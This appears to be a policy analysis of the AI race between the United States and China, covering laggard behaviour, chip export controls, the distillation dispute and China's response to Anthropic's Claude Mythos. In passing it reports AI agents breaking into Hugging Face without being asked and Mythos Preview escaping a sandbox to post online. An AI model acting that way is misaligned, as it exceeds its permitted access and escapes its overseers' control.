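A laggard can also give its model away. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing Llama's weights didn't hurt Meta, because Meta didn't sell access to models. The release did hurt companies that sold access. A lead can therefore increase misuse without making a laggard desperate enough to attack anyone, because criminals and hostile states can also use the model it releases to win users. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 when it was near the front, so being behind can't be the only reason companies release them.

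Finally, companies can loosen their safety commitments. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would not train or release models without adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

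Anthropic was already one of the leading companies then, so its motive was fear of falling behind. It also had a reason to change its rules that was unrelated to rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old rules, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was binding. He notes that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

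### Has one AI company attacked another?

There is no documented case of a frontier AI company deliberately attacking a rival's systems. The closest incident was in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

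Two other cases partly resemble an attack by a competitor. DeepSeek limited new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, but no public evidence connects a competitor to them. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with its model training. This was sabotage of an AI project, but it came from inside the company.

Companies in other industries have occasionally attacked rivals. In 2015 a senior official at Cellcom, a Liberian telecoms company, hired the British hacker Daniel Kaye to attack its competitor Lonestar. Kaye's attacks disrupted internet access across Liberia in 2016, and a British court sent him to prison in 2019.

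Kaye's sentence illustrates one difference between a company and a state. A government can protect its hackers from prosecution, but a chief executive who orders a break-in can go to prison and expose the company to huge lawsuits. An AI company would also need to keep the operation secret from employees who could report it or take a job with the victim. Some have spoken out. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

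Trailing companies also have financial reasons not to attack a leader. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion when it went public, and evidence that a company had carried out a criminal attack could wreck a share sale like that. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic while building AI of their own, so an attack on it would damage a company they partly own.

The misuse formula from earlier, *qB − k − sR*, also works for sabotage. If an attack has a 50% chance of success, a gain of 30, a cost of 1 and a 20% chance of being attributed, it is no longer worthwhile once the punishment exceeds 70, a small multiple of the gain. A company has everything to lose, so its punishment would easily exceed that, but North Korea's wouldn't. The companies' restraint is therefore weak evidence that states would show the same.

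Companies can legally ask governments to hold rivals back. Amodei has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used fear of China to seek government contracts and lighter regulation.

### Does a lead let the leader slow down?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, also ties caution to a lead. Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant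 lead".

The February version of the policy sets a high bar, with "highly capable" roughly meaning able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic decides for itself whether a lead is significant, and the policy sets no minimum number of months. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether the condition applies. Clear evidence that nobody else is close will be rare when the best model typically stays on top for seven weeks.

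A separate clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to match its competitors' safety measures if every competitor near the frontier has strong ones. Neither clause requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. The July version of the policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so but does not promise it.

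By September 2026 Anthropic was winning the AI race, in the view of Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside each company, with access like an employee's
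- agreed safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments

The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to on its own. Infobae points out that they let others watch what Anthropic does but don't slow it down. The second step would need an exemption from American antitrust law, because competitors can't simply agree to limit their progress. So even the company in front, run by someone who thought the danger was serious, didn't promise to slow down alone. This counts against the idea that the size of lead companies now have makes them much more cautious.

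Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. None of them committed to slowing development. A slowdown could keep Anthropic at the front just before it sold shares to the public, so its rivals' support is mildly reassuring about the motives behind the proposal. But they risked little by expressing support while the antitrust problem remained and President Trump opposed a slowdown.

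China's leadership, which called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" according to Alberto, had a clearer reason for suspicion. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that Amodei wants to slow down and also widen the American lead over China through chip controls. The article compares this to the Subversion case in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, and argues that chip controls wouldn't end that situation. That conclusion relies too heavily on a model in which racing costs nothing, however scarce chips are.

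In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos may be an example, but a company's own account of its sacrifices needs outside confirmation.

### Why secrecy makes a slowdown harder

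Fudenberg and Koh considered Amodei's proposal in their model, dated 24 September 2026. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

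In an invented example, developing at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, while a rival developing at full speed lowers it by 10%. Safety advances at half the full speed of development, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% if both slow down to match safety. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, so firms won't keep to the slower pace if racing carries a risk of disaster below 5% a year.

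A firm gives up more by slowing down when its rival will race regardless, because it loses half of its own 20% growth. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. If the risk is between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather slow down together, but each will do so only if it expects the other to.

Secrecy matters in this middle range. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, some time after building it, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same numbers, with payoffs in years of current profit.

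| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Both pace | Both race | Longest release delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.0 | 4.3 | None |
| 5.5% | 4.0 | 3.9 | About 5 months |
| 7% | 4.0 | 3.7 | About 2 years |
| 12% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Any |

Anthropic previewed Mythos about three months after training it. At a risk of 5.5%, pacing would survive that delay but not one twice as long. Amodei's evaluators could therefore do more than check safety. If they could tell rivals how far a company's internal models had advanced, the company would gain less by racing in secret. Pacing still wouldn't be guaranteed, because both firms racing can also be a stable outcome.

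Fudenberg and Koh's model offers less support for giving up a lead to improve safety. When one firm is ahead and slows down, the other races until it catches up. The leader is willing to slow down if it expects both firms to pace afterwards. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down wastes the lead. In one example, a leader facing such a rival races at once because this gives it a payoff of 0.3448, compared with 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up.

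The version with a release delay also assumes that an AI model can't cause a disaster until its developer releases it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. If unreleased models are dangerous, a firm racing in secret exposes its rival to a risk the rival can't see.

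## China's response to American chip controls

Meta and xAI could spend their way back towards the front because Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, would sell them its best products. Chinese companies can't do the same because the United States began blocking exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has since tightened the rules.

The controls were meant to preserve a lead. A month before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". China's response is the closest case we have of a capable state reacting to a rival's lead in AI, but China was reacting to the controls as well as to the lead, and the two effects are hard to separate.

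### Pressure from Beijing

In 2017, before the chip controls existed, Xi Jinping unveiled a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the government first reacted to ChatGPT with caution, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, which republished reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Regulators censored what chatbots could say, and at one point each company had to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before releasing a model.

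By early 2024, many Chinese companies were so far behind that they relied on Meta's Llama models. That spring, officials began pressing technology executives to build Chinese models. One leading company received calls from 10 government agencies in one month. Regulators simplified the approval process, and more than a dozen local governments offered researchers cheap computing power, some of it from restricted American chips obtained through underground channels.

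At least one of these measures was a direct response to the controls. After the Biden administration tightened them in late 2023, China's internet regulator made it easier for companies to train models on computers abroad. The rest could equally have been responses to ChatGPT.

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, nearly matched OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Little of this was due to the state campaign, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for most of the work through his hedge fund, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the controls began.

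The government became more ambitious after R1. A month later, Xi met Liang and other executives and told them to concentrate on AI. China now plans to link hundreds of data centres into a shared pool of computing power by 2028. In terms of the earlier payoff comparison, R1 raised Beijing's estimate of *p*, the chance of catching up, and Beijing spent more in response.

### Giving models away and putting them to work

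DeepSeek released R1's weights, and several Chinese competitors then released theirs, including Baidu, which had kept its models closed. Open release lets foreign developers test and improve a model for free. It also eases the chip shortage, because users run the model on their own computers. But it brings in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

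Beijing has also promoted the use of AI throughout the economy under a policy called "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In January 2026 eight government agencies issued a package of measures to support training, adapting and distilling models for manufacturing.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and robotics than about artificial general intelligence, partly because computing power and capital are scarce. This is the closest China's response comes to discouragement, since a country that can't win at the frontier has good reason to compete elsewhere. But Beijing ran a similar campaign, "Internet Plus", in 2015, so it would probably have promoted adoption even without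 the chip controls.

### Where China gets its chips

Chinese factories can't produce enough good AI chips. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and American rules have also restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of the AI chips it made in 2026. David Feith, a former American official who supports the controls, told Congress that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

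80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese companies get them in several ways:

- **Buying permitted chips.** In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, whose performance falls just under the export limits.
- **Smuggling.** One network replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion, as Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports.
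- **Renting abroad.** Until November 2026 the rules let a Chinese company rent chips that it couldn't buy. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers and carry it home.

Renting is the largest of these channels. According to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

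All of this is ordinary competition by a determined laggard, including the smuggling, which breaks American law but doesn't damage anyone's AI project.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The answer depends on what is being compared.

| Measured by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on its Capabilities Index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
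| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models from any country, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models' scores on dozens of tests in late 2026, and when American models reached them | 6.5 months |
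| 80,000 Hours | Total AI computing power | The US has about 16 times as much |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains that Epoch counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant. But Epoch compares the gap in points between open and closed models to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

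All the estimates in months also measure how long ago the leader reached the laggard's present level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. Only the second measure matters for a race, and it requires a forecast. The two are equal if both sides advance at the same speed. If a chip shortage slows Chinese progress, today's gap of six and a half months could take a year to close. Delayed releases, like that of Mythos, also hide part of the lead.

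Measured in months, the gap narrowed after 2023 but has changed little since early 2025. The evidence for the past year is mixed. The UK institute found that the gap was shrinking, while Epoch estimates it at four months, slightly more than its 2025 estimate of three. Stanford's AI Index reports the largest narrowing, to a performance difference of 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026), but we can't infer from a small difference in scores how long it would take to close.

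The gap in computing power shows no such narrowing. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), the author guessed that the overall gap hadn't changed much, though the gap in computing power used for training had grown somewhat. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu (or Z.ai), has suggested that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

### The dispute over distillation

According to estimates cited by 80,000 Hours, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones because Chinese companies have so much less computing power. The measured gap is 6.5 months, and many Americans attribute the difference to distillation. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Taken literally, these figures mean that distillation accounts for the whole difference and Chinese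 engineering for none of it, which seems too neat.

Epoch AI's own review also found, on evidence it called patchy, that distillation could help a developer as much as having several times the computing power. Researchers used DeepSeek's R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation therefore transfers a good deal of ability, but much less to a small model. Developers also still need computing power for models to learn by trial and error.

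In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models, Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those messages. Anthropic later said that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. According to Just Security, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' outputs and of hiding their access behind third-party services.

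On 8 September several American agencies, including the National Security Agency, also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of messages indicates a company's effort but doesn't measure how much its model improved.

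Chinese officials reply that distillation is a standard technique. In July, American officials raised the issue with them in Chengdu. An American official cited in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

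Distillation isn't illegal, and American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found the practice in both published research and industry. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

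The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation best explains why the top Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. Repeated distillation would produce a steady lag, but the same lag would appear if Chinese companies learned from published research or if both sides' computing power grew at similar rates.

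On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies whose covert, large-scale distillation amounted to theft, and to put them on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. Four days later Beijing told Washington to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had not blacklisted anyone over distillation by mid-October. Anthropic made its models harder to copy, partly by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. A leading developer can also withhold its best models from customers.

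### Rare earths

China's most effective reply to American pressure was to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and chipmakers need and that China largely controls. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring licences to export several of them. Shortages soon threatened factories in the United States and Europe, and Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week.

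The first restrictions are weak evidence of a response to the AI lead, because the tariffs were their immediate cause. They did affect American policy on AI chips, though. The United States had stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the controls, but allowed them again in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on rare earths.

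The next round of restrictions is better evidence. In late September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which could apply to foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October and agreed to a truce that suspended both measures.

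These restrictions cost Chinese exporters sales and led foreign governments to pay for alternative supplies. The Pentagon, for example, bought a stake in the American mining company MP Materials. Each time China uses such restrictions, it therefore makes the threat of future ones less effective. China has still kept some pressure on the United States. Its rare-earth exports there remain about 75% below their level before the controls, according to a think-tank estimate reported by CNN.

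China used its restrictions as a bargaining tool, announcing them and offering to relax them in return for concessions. It had neither given up nor turned to cheap disruptive attacks, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, which works best if nobody can prove who did it. A lagging country with that kind of leverage has less need for covert attacks than North Korea, which has little that other countries want to buy.

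### Chip rules and the Shenzhen summit

American policy has not been consistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration began allowing sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. The White House also held off on blacklisting DeepSeek before a meeting between Trump and Xi to avoid inflaming tensions, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

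On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for a summit, the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to any data centre in the world that will provide these companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, except those by American companies that report what they do. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

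China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi's meeting at APEC was friendly, and the Chinese account of it didn't mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump told Fox News that Nvidia might be able to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the best. That would preserve the American lead while still earning money from China. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which gives both governments a reason to keep their strongest measures in reserve.

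Four days after the summit, the United States blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia over the risk that they would divert chips. One was a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted chips (Global Times, *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

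The rental rule may already be affecting Chinese companies. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Lin cites anonymous sources for both forecasts in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Reuters reported Zhipu's delay only a week after the rule took effect, so other causes may have contributed.

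### Did the controls spur China or slow it down?

The controls may have provoked an effort that China wouldn't otherwise have made, or they may have slowed China in a competition it would have entered anyway.

For AI models, the evidence favours the second reading. The 2017 plan and Liang's first chip purchases both predate the controls. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Enforcement also seems to work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

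Supporters of the first reading point to DeepSeek's efficiency. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, told DW that the chip curbs had forced Chinese developers to be "more creative and efficient". A chip shortage does encourage efficiency, but *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the field's most important inventions came from companies with plenty of computing power, such as OpenAI and Google. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips; it might have been less efficient and still produced a better model.

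The first reading is stronger for chips. China's national semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round, the first after the 2022 controls, was 69% larger than the one before it, but the 2019 round had already grown by 47%. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 is stronger evidence. A government that only wanted the best models as soon as possible would have encouraged its companies to buy every H200 they could get. Beijing accepted slower progress in exchange for a chip industry that Washington can't cut off, probably in part because Washington had cut it off before. It may also have been shielding Huawei from competition, as it has protected companies in other industries.

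The controls probably slowed the development of Chinese AI models and sped up the development of Chinese chips. The slowdown in models should appear sooner. Chan expects the performance gap with American models to widen in the near term, but expects China to become less vulnerable to controls over time.

Giving up on frontier AI has been only a small part of China's response. In early 2025 the start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models because its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, thought only the technology giants could afford them. Like Adept, 01.AI lacked capital, and the Chinese giants kept training such models. There is no good evidence that the controls drove China to cheap disruptive attacks. Chinese state hackers were active long before 2022, so their more recent use of American AI models doesn't show that falling behind in AI motivated them.

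Comparing Chinese companies could soon provide better evidence about the controls. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, according to the consultant Paul Triolo, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. If the rental rule holds back the first two and the others keep pace using Huawei's chips, the controls will have helped create the competitor they were meant to prevent. If all four fall further behind, the case that the controls mainly slow China will be much stronger. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

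## China's response to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and said it would share the model only with selected organisations. None of the partners it named was Chinese. China's behaviour before and after this announcement is easier to compare than its behaviour before and after the US chip controls, because the United States tightened those over four years.

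April 2026 is therefore the closest thing in AI to a natural experiment, in which an outside event abruptly changes one condition and researchers compare behaviour before and after. The experiment is flawed because trade negotiations between Washington and Beijing continued through the same months, and nobody can observe what China would have done without Mythos. Beijing also learned at the same time that an American company was ahead and that AI had made hacking more dangerous for everyone, so a reaction to the danger can look just like a reaction to the lead.

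### What Mythos could do, and who could use it

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Mythos Preview found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that many programs use to play video. The model also broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, and posted information on the open internet. Anthropic said that some of the model's hacking ability came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. If so, rivals who build better general models should get that ability too.

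The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, checked Anthropic's claims. Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

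Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. Anthropic's lead over its closest American rival was also short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation in the institute's tests later that month.

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. The company offered them $100 million in free use so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. China also gained a little, because Chinese companies use Linux and FFmpeg and can install the same fixes.

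In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick briefly restricted access further by ordering Anthropic to obtain licences before providing two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign entity. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models until it reached a resolution with the administration, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. The order barely affected China, since Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies in 2025. It did affect allied countries, which complicates Amodei's plan to win over other states by sharing the benefits of AI.

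### Reactions in China from April to September

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic about Mythos. ChinaTalk, which translated some of the early reactions, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Amodei's views, but programmers there like using it. The technology outlet GeekPark published a defence of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public.

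An essay from Founder Park, GeekPark's publication for start-up founders, came closer to the prediction that a lead makes rivals despair. It argued that once leading companies stop selling their best models, trailing ones won't be able to distil them and will struggle even to find out how they work. It also joked that Anthropic could make money by selling protection to companies whose values it approved of. But the essay was about business prospects and never mentioned China directly.

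The Business Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that by August officials in Beijing were worried that the United States could use Mythos and similar models as weapons, and asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use them for normal purposes. The same people said officials were considering sanctions on American AI companies, or adding them to one of China's restricted lists, but weren't preparing any immediate action.

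China was holding those measures in reserve in case Washington punished Chinese AI companies, as Bessent had threatened to do over distillation. It had retaliated similarly in June, when it put export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon listed Alibaba and BYD as supporters of the Chinese military. The August plans are therefore evidence of how China responds to sanctions, but only weak evidence of how it responds to a rival's lead in AI. Chinese sanctions would also have done Anthropic little immediate harm, because it doesn't operate in China.

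The most senior public reaction came on 13 September from Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence service and secret police. In an article for the internet regulator's journal, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). Chen argued that such models make attacks much cheaper and reduce the skill needed to carry them out.

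Chen didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China. Hacking was only the second of the six risks he listed. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours and weaken the Party's control, which would worry him whoever led in AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen also criticised foreign export controls and closed models. An intelligence chief has reasons to play up foreign threats, so his article is better evidence of what Beijing wanted people to hear than of how frightened it was.

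Some Chinese users got access to Claude even though Chinese customers were blocked. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to run an automated search for software flaws. The group, which included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

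Chinese companies kept competing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months later, in July, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. The table shows Z.ai's reported scores, as quoted by Noahpinion. Nobody had independently verified them.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
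| ExploitBench: turn a flaw into a working attack | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3's small advantage on CyberGym attracted the most attention, but attackers also have to exploit the flaws they find, and Mythos 5 was much better at that. It also gained more from extra time, completing another 66 tasks between the second hour and the sixth, compared with another 25 for GLM-5.3.

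Moonshot's major releases come about six months apart, so it had probably started work on Kimi K3 before April. It would therefore be a mistake to credit Mythos with spurring these models. But the two releases show that Mythos didn't discourage Moonshot or Z.ai enough to make them stop.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months. This estimate is more reliable than Z.ai's scores because the institute ran its own cyber tests on two leading Chinese open-weight models. If the estimate is right, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026.

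### What the tests leave out

The institute can compare only the models it can test. Mythos existed for about three months before the preview, so a model four to seven months behind the announcement would be seven to ten months behind the finished model. Noahpinion notes that Anthropic says it has internal models better than Mythos. The Chinese government may also have unreleased models, which outsiders know even less about.

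A model's score also doesn't measure how many copies its owner can run. An attacker who wants to search thousands of networks at once needs a lot of computing power, and China has much less of it than the United States.

GLM-5.3 may be more useful to an attacker than Mythos, despite being five months behind the frontier, because it is easier to access and misuse. It is open-weight, so its users can remove its safeguards in private, whereas Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos and can monitor how they use it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' security properties can differ from those of other models in ways ordinary evaluations may miss.

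China could close the gap by stealing a model, and no test would show this beforehand. In December the Financial Times reported that sophisticated state-backed hackers, including Chinese ones, could still access Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that RAND, a research organisation, had made the assessment without access to its systems.

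### Chinese companies begin to hold back

By November, Chinese companies were deliberately making their models worse at hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users can't download the full version. In August, Z.ai had warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3's weights.

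The companies were partly responding to their own government. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models.

These steps resemble Anthropic's treatment of Mythos, and they came after Chinese models had moved closer to the frontier. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, thinks Beijing sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets that need tighter control as the gap narrows. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a different reason, saying that models will soon be good enough at hacking, and later at biology, to do real harm. Both explanations imply that a country that is behind in AI becomes more careful with its models as they improve. This is some reason to doubt that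 a wide American lead is the best way to get China to show restraint.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, says that removing hacking material from a model's training makes misuse harder but can't eliminate it. People can also keep using models they have already downloaded. Future comparisons will be harder to interpret, because a weak score on a hacking test may reflect what a Chinese company chose to remove rather than what it can build.

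### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments were talking about AI long before Mythos. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

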